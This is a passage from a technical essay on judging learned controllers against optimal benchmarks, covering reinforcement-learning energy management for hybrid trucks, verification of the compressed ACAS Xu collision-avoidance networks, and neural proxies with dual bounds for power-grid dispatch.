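Power does not explain all of the losses, because the original agents also lost more than 20% on the HHDDT drive, which needs about as much power as HFET. The HHDDT drive is about 115 miles long, compared with 103 for HFET, so unless the researchers rescaled the distance input for each route, the last part of the drive lay beyond any distance seen in training. Retraining didn't fix this, because the random drives were at most ten cycles long. The single power factor also left the pattern of acceleration unchanged.

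In an older experiment, Wu, Wedernikow and colleagues (*Towards Optimal Energy Management Strategy for Hybrid Electric Vehicle with Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) trained agents for two plug-in hybrids on the worldwide test cycle. The cars kept to the required speed on two other cycles but missed it on US06, which is hard, and on the old European cycle, which is gentle and has more urban driving. The researchers had put the speed requirement into the reward instead of enforcing it, as with the truck's charge floor. A car that drives more slowly than required uses less energy, so lower consumption on US06 and the European cycle can't fairly count as a saving.

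### What a point of charge is worth

Jaleel and colleagues tried to allow for the truck agents' different final charges with a "total" score, which adds the percentage difference in fuel economy to the percentage difference in final charge. On US06, the transformer had the worst fuel economy of the three agents, at 12.69% below the optimum. But its final charge was 6.93% above the optimum, which gave it the best total, −5.76%.

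The two percentages have different bases. The transformer's extra charge was 1.14 percentage points, or 3.7 kWh, equivalent to about a quarter of a gallon on a drive that used 28 gallons. That is less than 1% of the fuel, but it counts for almost 7% in the score. The score also depends on the target charge. One point of charge is always the same amount of energy, but it is 6% of a final charge of 16% and only 2% of a final charge of 50%.

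Converting the leftover charge into fuel at 15 kWh a gallon makes the comparison fairer. The figures below are the extra fuel each agent used compared with dynamic programming, after that correction.

| Network | HFET | US06 | HHDDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 13% | 10% | 13% |
| GRU | 15% | 5% | 18% |
| Transformer | 10% | 14% | 10% |

The feedforward network comes second on every drive, which weakens the study's conclusion that networks with a memory consistently generalise better. On HHDDT the GRU travelled slightly further on a gallon than the feedforward network, but it finished with its battery charge 1.7 points lower, and replacing that energy would have taken more fuel than it had saved. The feedforward network ranks first on HHDDT by the "total" score, although the transformer used less fuel even after the correction for battery charge.

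Even the corrected ranking may be due to chance. Jaleel and colleagues used a single random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the random choices made in training. Reinforcement-learning results often vary from seed to seed, so one run per network isn't enough to tell whether a difference of three or four points comes from the architecture or from luck. The transformer's engine commands also fluctuated more than a real engine could follow well, and the researchers say the transformer needs to run faster to work in real time.

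The US06 percentages also make the agents look better than they were. The feedforward network used about 0.6 gallons more than the optimum on its training cycle and about 2.4 gallons more on US06, which is a harder cycle. Its percentage shortfall in fuel economy still fell, from 12.57% to 7.72%, because US06 takes more than six times as much fuel as the training cycle with any controller.

### How much worse can it get?

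A general inequality limits how far the average gap can rise when conditions change. Let g be the gap on one drive, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability distribution of drives in testing and Q the distribution in use. Then

mean of g under Q ≤ mean of g under P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of drives. If motorway drives made up 80% of all drives in testing and 50% in use, and no other set of drives changed by more, the distance is 0.30. The bound holds because changing P into Q moves a total probability of TV from some drives to others, and each unit moved raises the mean gap by at most 1, which happens when it moves from a drive with no gap to one with the largest gap.

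With a mean gap of 0.03 in testing and a distance of 0.30, the mean gap in use is at most 0.33. It reaches 0.33 if the 30% of trips that disappeared all had a gap of 0 and the trips that replaced them all have a gap of 1. If g = 1 means twice the optimal fuel, a controller that averaged 3% extra fuel in testing could average 33% in use. If g = 1 means three times the optimal fuel, the same 3% is a gap of 0.015, and the bound is 0.315, or 63% extra fuel.

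The inequality assumes that the gap on any given drive stays the same. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a related bound for classifiers that adds a term for concept shift. For the truck, a "drive" would have to be defined by the load and the battery's condition as well as the route, or the inequality would need a similar term.

The bound is useless for the Ohio State tests. P gave probability 1 to HFET and Q gave probability 1 to US06, so the distance is 1 and the bound exceeds 1, but g can never exceed 1. Retraining did not change this, because no multiple of HFET is exactly US06. Total variation treats two drives as entirely different even if they differ by a single kilowatt. A bound that accounted for similarity would need another assumption, such as a limit on how fast the gap can grow as the power demand moves away from what the agent was trained on.

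Even when the distance is below 1, engineers usually don't know its value. Before deployment, they have no sample of future driving. Collecting one later doesn't fully solve the problem because, as the survey notes, the distance between arbitrary distributions cannot be estimated from finite samples. Two recorded trips almost never match second by second, so two sets of recordings would appear completely different even if they came from the same road in the same week.

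Researchers can instead assume a limit on the distance. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) trains robot controllers with a guarantee for every new distribution within a chosen divergence of the training one. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) gives a bound of the same form as the one above, but replaces TV with the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much distributions differ. A divergence of 0.18 again adds 0.30 to the bound. This divergence is infinite if the new distribution includes anything that had probability zero in training, such as US06. With either method, someone has to choose the limit, and the guarantee no longer holds if real conditions exceed it.

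A better training method cannot fix this with the same data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why in the case of classifiers. If two possible new environments would have produced identical training data but require different answers, no method that uses only those data can guarantee a low error in both. The truck's training drives contain no demand above 325 kW. They would look the same whether the best response to 394 kW was to run the engine at full power beforehand or to rely on the battery, so choosing correctly requires a model of the truck or new data.

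### Sixty million kilometres of recorded driving

The practical remedy is to train on more varied data, so that fewer conditions fall outside the training range. *Data-driven energy management for electric vehicles using offline reinforcement learning* (2025), published in *Nature Communications* by a group at the Beijing Institute of Technology, describes a controller for fuel-cell vehicles trained on more than 60 million km of data. The training data drew on records from a Chinese monitoring system for electric vehicles.

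In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from another controller's records and never experiments on the vehicle. This makes real data usable, but the records contain only the results of actions that controller took. The algorithm has to estimate the result of any other action, and if it picks the action with the best estimate, it will tend to pick one it has overestimated. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) describes the usual remedies, which keep the new controller close to the recorded behaviour or make the estimates pessimistic.

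The Beijing Institute of Technology group took the first approach, according to the university's own account, *BIT makes new advances on energy management for electric vehicles*. They combined behavioural cloning, which trains the controller to copy recorded actions, with a discriminator, typically a second network that learns to tell the controller's actions from the recorded ones. The controller reached 88% of the theoretical optimum at first and 98.6% after two updates with more data. If the percentage is the optimal cost divided by the controller's cost, as in LearningEMS, the extra cost over the optimum fell from about 14% to 1.4%.

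This is good evidence that a controller can improve from operating records, but weaker evidence about conditions outside them. The group reports that the controller generalises to unseen and "corner-case" scenarios. However, the 98.6% was measured after the updates, so it shows how well the controller performs once it has learned from new data, not how well it performs when it first meets a new condition. The number of kilometres doesn't show this either, since a billion kilometres below 325 kW would still contain no example of 394 kW.

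The optimum still depends on a model, because a vehicle's records show only the results of the choices it actually made. According to the university, the training data also combined real records with simulated data from a digital model of the vehicle.

Researchers disagree, even within the same institute, about how good the records must be. The university says that the method is "independent of data quality" and can learn from poor or random decisions. Niu and He (2024), in *A data-driven solution for intelligent power allocation of connected hybrid electric vehicles*, found that current offline methods need high-quality data that are hard to obtain in practice. Random decisions may be more useful than those of a competent but rigid rule, because they show the results of many different actions in similar situations. Even millions of kilometres of records from a fleet that follows one rule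 could reveal little about how other actions would perform.

Su, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative model-enabled lifelong reinforcement learning for robust energy management* that retraining a controller directly on new driving may damage what it had already learned. The truck agents' losses on HFET after retraining may be an example. Engineers also have to decide when to update a controller. *Energy management optimization for connected hybrid electric vehicle using offline reinforcement learning* (2023) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for this, a measure of difference that stays finite even when the new data contain something absent from the old data. Engineers can use it to detect that driving has changed, but not to predict how much the change will affect fuel use.

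A large dataset would allow a much stronger test than a random split. *Learning-augmented optimization and control of long-haul mobility propulsion systems* tests on a random 30% of its recorded heavy-vehicle drives. Like the unseen cycles in LearningEMS, those drives come from the same pool as the training data. With 60 million km of driving, researchers could withhold every mountain route, every trip in freezing weather or every drive above a certain load, and measure the controller's gap to the offline optimum on those trips before any update.

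## Aircraft collision avoidance: a network trained to copy an optimal table

In the vehicle studies, the optimum can be computed only after a drive is over. For aircraft collision avoidance, engineers can compute the best action in advance for every situation in their model, but the resulting table is difficult to carry on board because it fills gigabytes of memory.

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it compares the position, heading and speed of its own aircraft, the ownship, with those of a nearby aircraft, the intruder. It then issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second.

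The advisories come from an encounter model, which gives the probability of each way the two aircraft may move next and assigns costs to collisions and unnecessary alerts. Dynamic programming works backwards as it did for the battery, but averages over the possible next states:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the system issues advisory a in state s. Q(s, a) is the expected total penalty for issuing that advisory if all later advisories are optimal, so the best advisory has the lowest Q. In an invented example, suppose the penalty is 1 for a turn and 1,000 for a collision, and turning always prevents the collision. The best advisory is then to turn whenever the risk of collision without a turn exceeds 0.1%.

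The recursion uses probabilities instead of a recorded future, so its result is the lowest expected cost that any causal controller can achieve, not a hindsight optimum. The vehicle comparisons had no such benchmark. The result holds only within this model and when the aircraft's state is known exactly.

### From two gigabytes to 2.4 megabytes

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes a table with seven state variables: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The grid has 120 million states with five scores each. Even after engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, it took up over 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers.

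The researchers trained a network with 600,000 parameters, which takes up 2.4 MB, to reproduce the table's scores. In many states two advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small error can change which one is best. The training therefore penalised errors that could change the best advisory more heavily. This raised the share of the table's turn advisories that the network reproduced from 72–74% to 90–94%. The network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of all states, or about 2.5 million.

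In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had fewer near mid-air collisions than the table it copied, 1.27 per 10,000 encounters against 1.55. The table is optimal for its model and grid, but neither matches the simulator exactly. The simulation included sensor noise and states between the grid points. For states between grid points, the table uses the nearest point, while the network's scores vary smoothly. In one encounter, the table changed direction late, which led to a near collision that the network avoided by turning earlier.

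The network was also about 50 times slower than a table lookup. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and vertical timing. In 10 million simulated encounters, their initial version had 25% more near collisions than an updated table. After two changes to the training data, the networks had 1.4% fewer near collisions than the table but reversed the direction of a turn 16% more often.

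### Proving what a network will output

Worst-case properties of these networks can be proved because their hidden units are simple. Each one, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Every unit is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear formula. A linear-programming solver can then check whether any input that produces this pattern violates a property.

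For example, take an invented network whose input x is the distance to the intruder in thousands of feet and whose output is

y = max(0, 6 − x) − max(0, x − 4)

A positive y means "turn". The solver can prove that the network orders a turn at every distance up to 4,500 feet by checking only two cases, because max(0, 6 − x) is always on in this range. If max(0, x − 4) is off, x is at most 4 and y = 6 − x, which is at least 2. If it is on, x lies between 4 and 4.5 and y = 10 − 2x, which is at least 1. The same claim for distances up to 6,000 feet is false, and the solver would return a counterexample such as x = 5.5, where y = −1.

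A network with n units can have 2ⁿ cases, and each of the 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu has 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, so all known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Their solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It lets a unit's input and output disagree temporarily, corrects the disagreements one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, so most of the 2³⁰⁰ cases never arise. Similar solvers can bound the worst error of networks used in power grids.

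Katz and colleagues proved several properties of single decisions. For example, a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does so if the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs do not alter the advisory.

These checks have since become much faster. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports many checks finishing within 30 seconds, some with a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes 186 of the checks, covering four properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each. It allows 116 seconds per check, the same limit as in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks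 Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

When a network violates a property, engineers also need to know how often it does so. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network outputs "clear of conflict" where a property forbids it. The probability depends on the assumed distribution of encounters and still covers only one decision at a time.

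### Searching backwards from a collision

Whether two aircraft collide depends on the sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between advisories. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved closed-loop safety for a simplified system in which both aircraft fly at fixed speeds. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted to prove it for the 45 prototype networks over their full range of speeds and angles.

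The assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors make no errors. Real conditions are harder, so a system that fails under these assumptions has a serious fault.

Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network. This is called state quantisation. It leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the computer can simply run the network on each one instead of reasoning about its units. The search then works backwards:

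1. Take every state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, which counts as a near mid-air collision. Divide these states into cells. With grid steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. This calculation is exact because the motion during one second of a fixed turn is linear.
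3. Run the networks on every grid state in that earlier region, and keep only the states in which they would have issued the advisory that led to the cell.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to that cell. If the search reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.

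An encounter found this way comes from the system with rounded inputs, so Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks without rounding. If the replay was safe, they refined the grid and searched again. They prove that this process eventually either verifies that the rounded system is safe or finds a near collision in the original one. With the coarse grid, it usually found a near collision in the original system in less than a minute.

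In one of these encounters, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100. The ownship starts about 2,200 feet to the left of the intruder's path and is moving away from it. If the ownship flew straight, the two aircraft would pass about 4,260 feet apart, but the networks turn it to the right.

| Time (s) | Distance apart (ft) | Advisory | Total right turn so far (°) |
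|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | Clear of conflict | 0 |
| 7 | 54,540 | Weak right | 0 |
| 30 | 31,859 | Weak right | 34.5 |
| 54 | 7,604 | Strong right | 70.5 |
| 58 | 3,418 | Weak right | 82.5 |
| 61 | 254 | Strong right | 88.5 |

The system has caused a near collision. Bak and Tran point out that a safety score can hide such cases if it only compares the total number of near collisions with and without the system.

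The intruder in this example flies at about 650 knots, which makes the example less relevant to real traffic. That speed is within the networks' training range, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 600 knots as the highest ground speed in the ACAS X standards. In another of Bak and Tran's examples, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second (231 knots) and the ownship at 111, and they still nearly collide after 159 seconds. Late in the encounter, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and its measured angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The advisory then changes from weak left to strong right, although the aircraft have barely moved relative to each other. Bak and Tran think the jump in angle probably caused the near collision.

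They also tried to prove safety for a narrower range of speeds. With the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system is safe in all 3.7 million cases, and checking them took 32 minutes. But this range starts at 592 knots, so it overlaps the speeds that the standards allow by less than ten knots. With the ownship at 964 feet per second, the original networks again led to a near collision. The proof checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the collision zone in half a second, so the proof does not strictly rule out a near collision between checks.

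Random simulation also found some of the failures. An average of 17 in every 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude, under the same ideal assumptions, ended in a near collision. But in 150 million such simulations, no near collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, so random simulation missed the one at 390 feet per second that the backward search found.

### Why agreement did not make the system safe

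The 2.07% disagreement in the 2016 study is an average over all grid states, most of which need no turn. The table's turn advisories matter most in an encounter, and the network gave a different advisory for 6–10% of them.

Small disagreements can also add up. If the small networks disagreed with the table as often as the large one, and the errors were independent, an encounter with 60 advisories would contain at least one disagreement about 70% of the time. Most disagreements would be harmless, because the two best advisories often have similar scores. But each advisory changes the next state. In the encounter in the table above, each weak turn moved the heading by only 1.5 degrees, but 47 in a row brought the ownship back towards the intruder's path.

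The properties of single decisions could not prevent this. When the networks first advised a turn, the intruder was over ten miles away and on course to miss by 4,260 feet, so a rule for close intruders on a collision course would not have applied. A rule requiring a turn would not have helped either, because the turn was the mistake. To rule out that turn, a property must cover the motion of both aircraft and all later advisories.

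Bak and Tran did not run the original table on these encounters, so it is unclear how many of the failures come from the compression. In another example, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. A perfect copy of the table could fail in the same way, because the system does not react to an intruder beyond that range.

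### Using the table where the network is wrong

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a hybrid that removes the compression errors. They divide the state space into boxes whose corners are points of the table. A solver then checks whether every advisory the network can output in a box is also one of the table's advisories for that box. If the solver cannot prove this, the aircraft stores the table's entries for the box. In flight, a simple check selects the stored entries if the current box has any, and the network otherwise. This is a special case of runtime assurance, with the table as the backup.

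To make the proof manageable, the researchers fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and kept both aircraft at the same altitude. This left 304,000 boxes. A fast approximate tool handled many of them in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours for the rest. The full range of speeds would require about 36.8 billion boxes, which would take more than 600 years to check at the same pace, although many computers could share the work.

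Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds usually represent the worst case. But in the near collisions that Bak and Tran found, the two aircraft flew at very different speeds, so a proof at two nearly equal speeds does not cover them. The guarantee is also slightly weaker than exact agreement, because in about 13% of the boxes the table has more than one advisory, and the network may then output any of them.

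Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, published an open version of the hybrid in 2026 for two simplified systems, one with horizontal and one with vertical advisories. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored a correction for each wrong answer. On average, the networks were right at 99.65% of the points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the corrections, both hybrids match the table at every grid point. When the aircraft's state falls between grid points, the system rounds it to the nearest point. The aircraft is therefore in effect using a table with rounded inputs, and Bak and Tran's backward search could test that table directly for collisions.

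The hybrids take up 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB, which the researchers compare with at least 4 GiB for the full ACAS X table. This overstates the compression, because the simplified systems have far fewer states. In the horizontal system both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and a grid for the full standard would have about 20,000 times as many points per network. Storing only the best advisory for each grid point in the simplified systems, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the hybrids. The researchers call their results a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for a certified system.

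Sensor errors also leave the exact state uncertain, so the real system averages the scores over several possible states and then picks the best advisory. The networks that Christensen and colleagues chose learn only which advisory is best, not the scores. Even perfect agreement in every individual state would therefore not show that the hybrid gives the same advisory as the table when the state is uncertain.

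### Errors in the table itself

All of these comparisons treat the table as correct. If the encounter model is wrong, a perfect copy of the table will repeat the resulting errors. In the earlier example with invented costs, suppose the model puts the risk of collision without a turn at 0.05%, while the true risk is 0.5%. The table gives "clear of conflict", which has a true expected cost of 5, although turning would cost only 1. The network gives the same advisory, so comparing it with the table doesn't reveal the error.

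Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen found a flaw in the table. It often issued "clear of conflict" in the middle of an encounter, followed by another turn command. They discovered how common this was only when they measured these interruptions in simulation. They then changed the table's values and trained new networks. Comparing the old networks with the old table would not have revealed the problem, because a faithful copy would have had the same interruptions.

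Simulation can reveal a wrong probability in the encounter model only if the simulated traffic comes from an independent source, such as radar recordings of real flights. But these recordings cover only the aircraft that were flying at the time. If a new type of drone can turn more sharply than the model allows, the table's advisories may no longer be safe near it, even though the network still matches the table as often as before.

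## Power-grid dispatch: bounding the gap without solving for the optimum

The collision-avoidance table covered every combination of seven discretized variables. A power grid can have thousands of loads, so nobody can tabulate the optimum for every combination of them. A solver can still find the optimum for one combination at a time, often in a fraction of a second if the model is simple enough, but operators want to examine so many combinations that solving them all is difficult.

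Optimal power flow is the problem of choosing each generator's output to meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding the limits of any generator or line. The operator knows the demand at each bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. In the full alternating-current (AC) version, the power on a line depends on products of the voltages at its two ends. This makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may stop at a plan that is cheaper than similar plans but not the cheapest overall. The DC approximation treats the size of each voltage as fixed, which makes the problem a linear programme whose optimum a solver can reliably find. Operators often use it, although *Learning Optimal Power Flow Value Functions with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) warns that it can lead to costly or unsafe decisions far from the usual operating point.

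Wind and solar power make future conditions less certain, so operators want to test many scenarios. Studying one day under 10,000 scenarios means solving 240,000 hourly problems. A neural network trained to imitate the solver is much faster. *High-Fidelity Machine Learning Approximations of Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (Chatzos, Fioretto and colleagues, 2020) reported that such networks produced AC plans for French grids of up to 3,400 buses in milliseconds, at costs within 0.01% of the optimum.

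### Average and worst-case violations

A plan can be close to the optimal cost and still overload a line. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) was the first paper to prove how large such violations can become for neural networks that imitate the DC solver. Venzke, Qu and colleagues trained small networks, with three layers of 50 units, on grids of 9 to 300 buses. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. A solver then searched the whole range of inputs, as in the aircraft proofs, but this time for the largest violation.

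The table compares the average violation on the test set, the largest violation among all 100,000 training and test samples, and the proven worst case. All figures are in megawatts and averaged over five trained networks.

| Grid | Limit | Average | Worst sample | Proven worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | Generator | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
| 57 buses | Line | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | Generator | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
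| 118 buses | Line | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | Generator | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |
| 300 buses | Line | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst generator violation is over 120 times the average and equals 23.5% of the grid's maximum load. The worst line overload is 33 times the largest found in 100,000 samples. On the 57-bus grid, the solver proved that no load pattern in the range can overload a line.

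About half of the worst generator violations occurred at the slack generator, which supplies whatever power the other generators' planned output doesn't cover. The errors of all the other generators can add up there.

These violations hardly showed up in the cost. On the 118-bus grid, the proven worst excess cost was only 1.6% of the cost at full load. On the 300-bus grid, the average plan was 0.02% cheaper than the optimum, which is possible only because the plans violated limits that the optimum had to satisfy.

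The worst cases lay at the edge of the load range, so Venzke and colleagues trained networks on loads of 60–100% and checked them only between 68% and 92%. On the three grids they examined, every worst-case figure fell below a fifth of its original value. For the 118-bus generators, a fifth is still about 200 MW. The guarantee also holds only while loads stay in the narrower range. The researchers left out loads above 100% because the grid often cannot meet them, and they assumed that no line goes out of service. Their proofs therefore don't cover many of the emergencies in which an operator would most want a reliable answer.

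### Putting the worst case into training

Later work has tried to reduce worst-case violations as well as measure them. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, reduced them by building the grid's equations into training. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, extended the approach to AC grids of 57 to 793 buses. At each training step, their program calculates an upper limit on the violations over the whole load range and adjusts the neural network to lower it. The calculation is fast enough to repeat thousands of times because it replaces each nonlinear function with straight lines above and below it, but the resulting limit can be much higher than the true worst case.

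On the 793-bus grid, this training reduced the proven upper bound on generator violations from 3,820 units to 4.66. If a unit is the usual 100 MW, the first figure is 382,000 MW, on a grid with a total load of 13,218 MW. Giraud and colleagues attribute such huge values mainly to loose bounds and to the few minutes allowed for each check. The worst violation in the test samples was 0.75 units with ordinary training and 0.76 with the new method. The true worst case is therefore between 0.75 and 3,820 units for the ordinary network, and between 0.76 and 4.66 for the new one. The training clearly made the network easier to check, but these figures don't show how much safer it became.

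The remaining violations are also too large for normal operation. The proven limit on voltage violations is still 0.35 of the nominal voltage on the 793-bus grid. Giraud and colleagues point out that an operator can cut a generator's planned output back to its limit, but cannot do the same with voltages and line flows, which follow from the physics. Even when an operator can cut a generator's output, another plant has to supply the missing power.

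This network predicts voltages and calculates everything else from them, which makes it about 60,000 times faster than the solver, but its plans don't exactly match demand. The match averaged 98.7% across the whole grid but was only 84.9% at individual loads, because surpluses and shortages at different buses cancel out in the total. A second type of network predicts generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow calculation. Its plans meet demand exactly, but it is only 140 times faster than the solver, and the researchers could not prove anything about its line flows.

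### A price that bounds the cost

In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) consider worst-case checks over a whole range of demand too pessimistic for deciding whether to use a network. One bad load pattern can disqualify a network that does well on almost all others. They instead check each plan as the network produces it, which requires a lower bound on the optimal cost for that demand.

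A price can provide this bound. Let D be the demand, c_i the cost per megawatt-hour of plant i, u_i its capacity and p_i its output, and choose any price λ. Then every plan that meets demand satisfies

cost = Σ c_i p_i = λD − Σ (λ − c_i) p_i ≥ λD − Σ max(0, λ − c_i) u_i

The second equality holds because the outputs add up to D. The inequality holds because a plant maximizes its profit at price λ by running at full capacity when λ exceeds its cost and staying off otherwise. The right-hand side does not depend on the plan, so no plan, including the optimal one, can cost less than this amount. This result is called weak duality, and the right-hand side is a dual bound.

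Suppose demand is 100 MW for one hour. Plant A costs $20 per MWh and can supply up to 80 MW, while plant B costs $50 and can supply up to 60 MW. A network proposes 70 MW from A and 30 MW from B, which costs $2,900. A second network proposes a price of $45. At that price, A could make a profit of $25 on each of its 80 MWh and B would stay off, so the bound is

45 × 100 − 25 × 80 = $2,500

The plan costs $400 more than the bound, so the operator can tell without running a solver that it is at most 16% above the optimum. The optimum uses all 80 MW of A and 20 MW of B and costs $2,600, so the plan is actually 11.5% above it. Of the $400 gap, $300 is the plan's excess cost and $100 comes from the imperfect price used in the bound. A price of $50 would have given a bound of exactly $2,600, while $20 and $60 would have given valid but looser bounds of $2,000 and $2,200.

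The percentage gap has to use the bound as its denominator because the optimum is unknown. If the bound is positive, this percentage can overstate the true gap but not understate it, because the bound is never above the optimum. On a grid with line limits, each line also gets a price, and the calculation works the same way.

Klamkin and colleagues use the certified gap to build a hybrid solver. The operator sets a tolerance, such as 1%. The program uses the network's plan if the certified gap is within that tolerance and calls a conventional solver otherwise. With a 1% tolerance, it would call the conventional solver for the two-plant example.

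### Training a network to propose prices

The first dual network for power grids, by Qiu, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, addressed a simplified version of the AC problem. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024), in *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization*, generalised the approach to a large class of convex problems, which includes linear programmes. For power dispatch it works as follows:

1. The network reads the demand and predicts the price of power and the prices of the line limits.
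2. A formula fills in the remaining dual variables, which are the values of each plant's upper and lower limits. If the price exceeds a plant's cost, the value of its upper limit is the difference. In the example, this is the $25 for plant A.
3. The program calculates the bound and adjusts the network to raise it.

The second step ensures that the prices always give a valid bound, even if the network is untrained. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck prove that it also gives the highest bound possible for the predicted prices. The third step needs no examples solved in advance, because a higher bound is always better. At a price of $45, the most profitable output is 80 MW for plant A and nothing for plant B, which leaves 20 MW of demand uncovered. Raising the price by $1 therefore raises the bound by $20. Above $50, both plants would earn the most at full capacity and supply 40 MW too much, so each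 further dollar lowers the bound by $40. Training moves the price towards $50, which gives the highest bound.

The plans that the other network proposes also need correcting, because the bound on the gap applies only if the plan meets demand. Klamkin and colleagues first keep each plant within its limits. If the total is too low, they raise every plant's output by the same fraction of its spare capacity. For example, a proposal of 60 MW from A and 30 MW from B is 10 MW short. The plants have 20 and 30 MW to spare, so each adds a fifth of that, and the plan becomes 64 and 36 MW.

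The researchers train both networks together to reduce the gap between the plan's cost and the bound. In a second version, they count only the part of the gap above the tolerance, so training concentrates on the problems that would otherwise go to the solver.

### How often the solver is still needed

Klamkin and colleagues tested the hybrid on 240,000 new demand patterns for each of three models of the European grid, using the DC approximation. The table shows how many times faster the hybrid was than a conventional solver on 24 processors, with networks trained for a tolerance of 1%.

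| Grid | 0.5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 buses | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 buses | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 buses | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

By a rough estimate from the published times, about 1.5% of the problems on the largest grid went to the solver at a tolerance of 0.5%, and only a few dozen of the 240,000 at 1%. On the smallest grid, around half went to the solver at 0.5%. Networks trained to reduce the whole gap did much better on that grid at that tolerance, with a speed-up of 168, but reached only 589 at 1%. An operator has to choose the tolerance before training, because a network trained for 1% may be almost useless at 0.5%.

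The speed-ups exclude training time. On the largest grid, the conventional solver took about 12 minutes for all 240,000 problems, while training took 70 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. The networks save time overall only if the operator uses them for at least six batches of this size before retraining them. The solver took about 0.07 seconds per problem on one processor, so an operator who needs one DC plan every few minutes saves almost no time by using the networks.

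Average gaps also hide large differences in the quality of the bounds. In Tanneau and Van Hentenryck's tests on production planning, the bound was on average 0.23 to 1.03% from the true optimum, but the largest gap was 21.7%. A bound that poor would make the hybrid call the solver when the plan might have been good enough, but it would not lead the hybrid to accept a bad plan.

### Demand outside the training range

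The inequality behind the bound contains only the current demand, costs and capacities. It holds regardless of where the price came from, so unlike a statistical bound, it also applies to out-of-distribution inputs.

Suppose the networks were trained on demand of up to 110 MW and demand is now 130 MW. The optimum is 80 MW from A and 50 MW from B, which costs $4,100. If the second network still outputs $45, the bound is $3,850 and the optimal plan has a certified gap of 6.5%. If the unfamiliar input makes it output $20, the bound drops to $2,600 and the same plan's certified gap rises to 58%. The bound is still correct, but the operator can no longer use it to recognise a good plan.

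An extreme price can also make the bound negative. At $500, the bound is −$400, and dividing the gap by it gives a negative percentage. A program that checked only whether the percentage was below 1% would then accept any plan, however expensive, so it must first check that the bound is positive.

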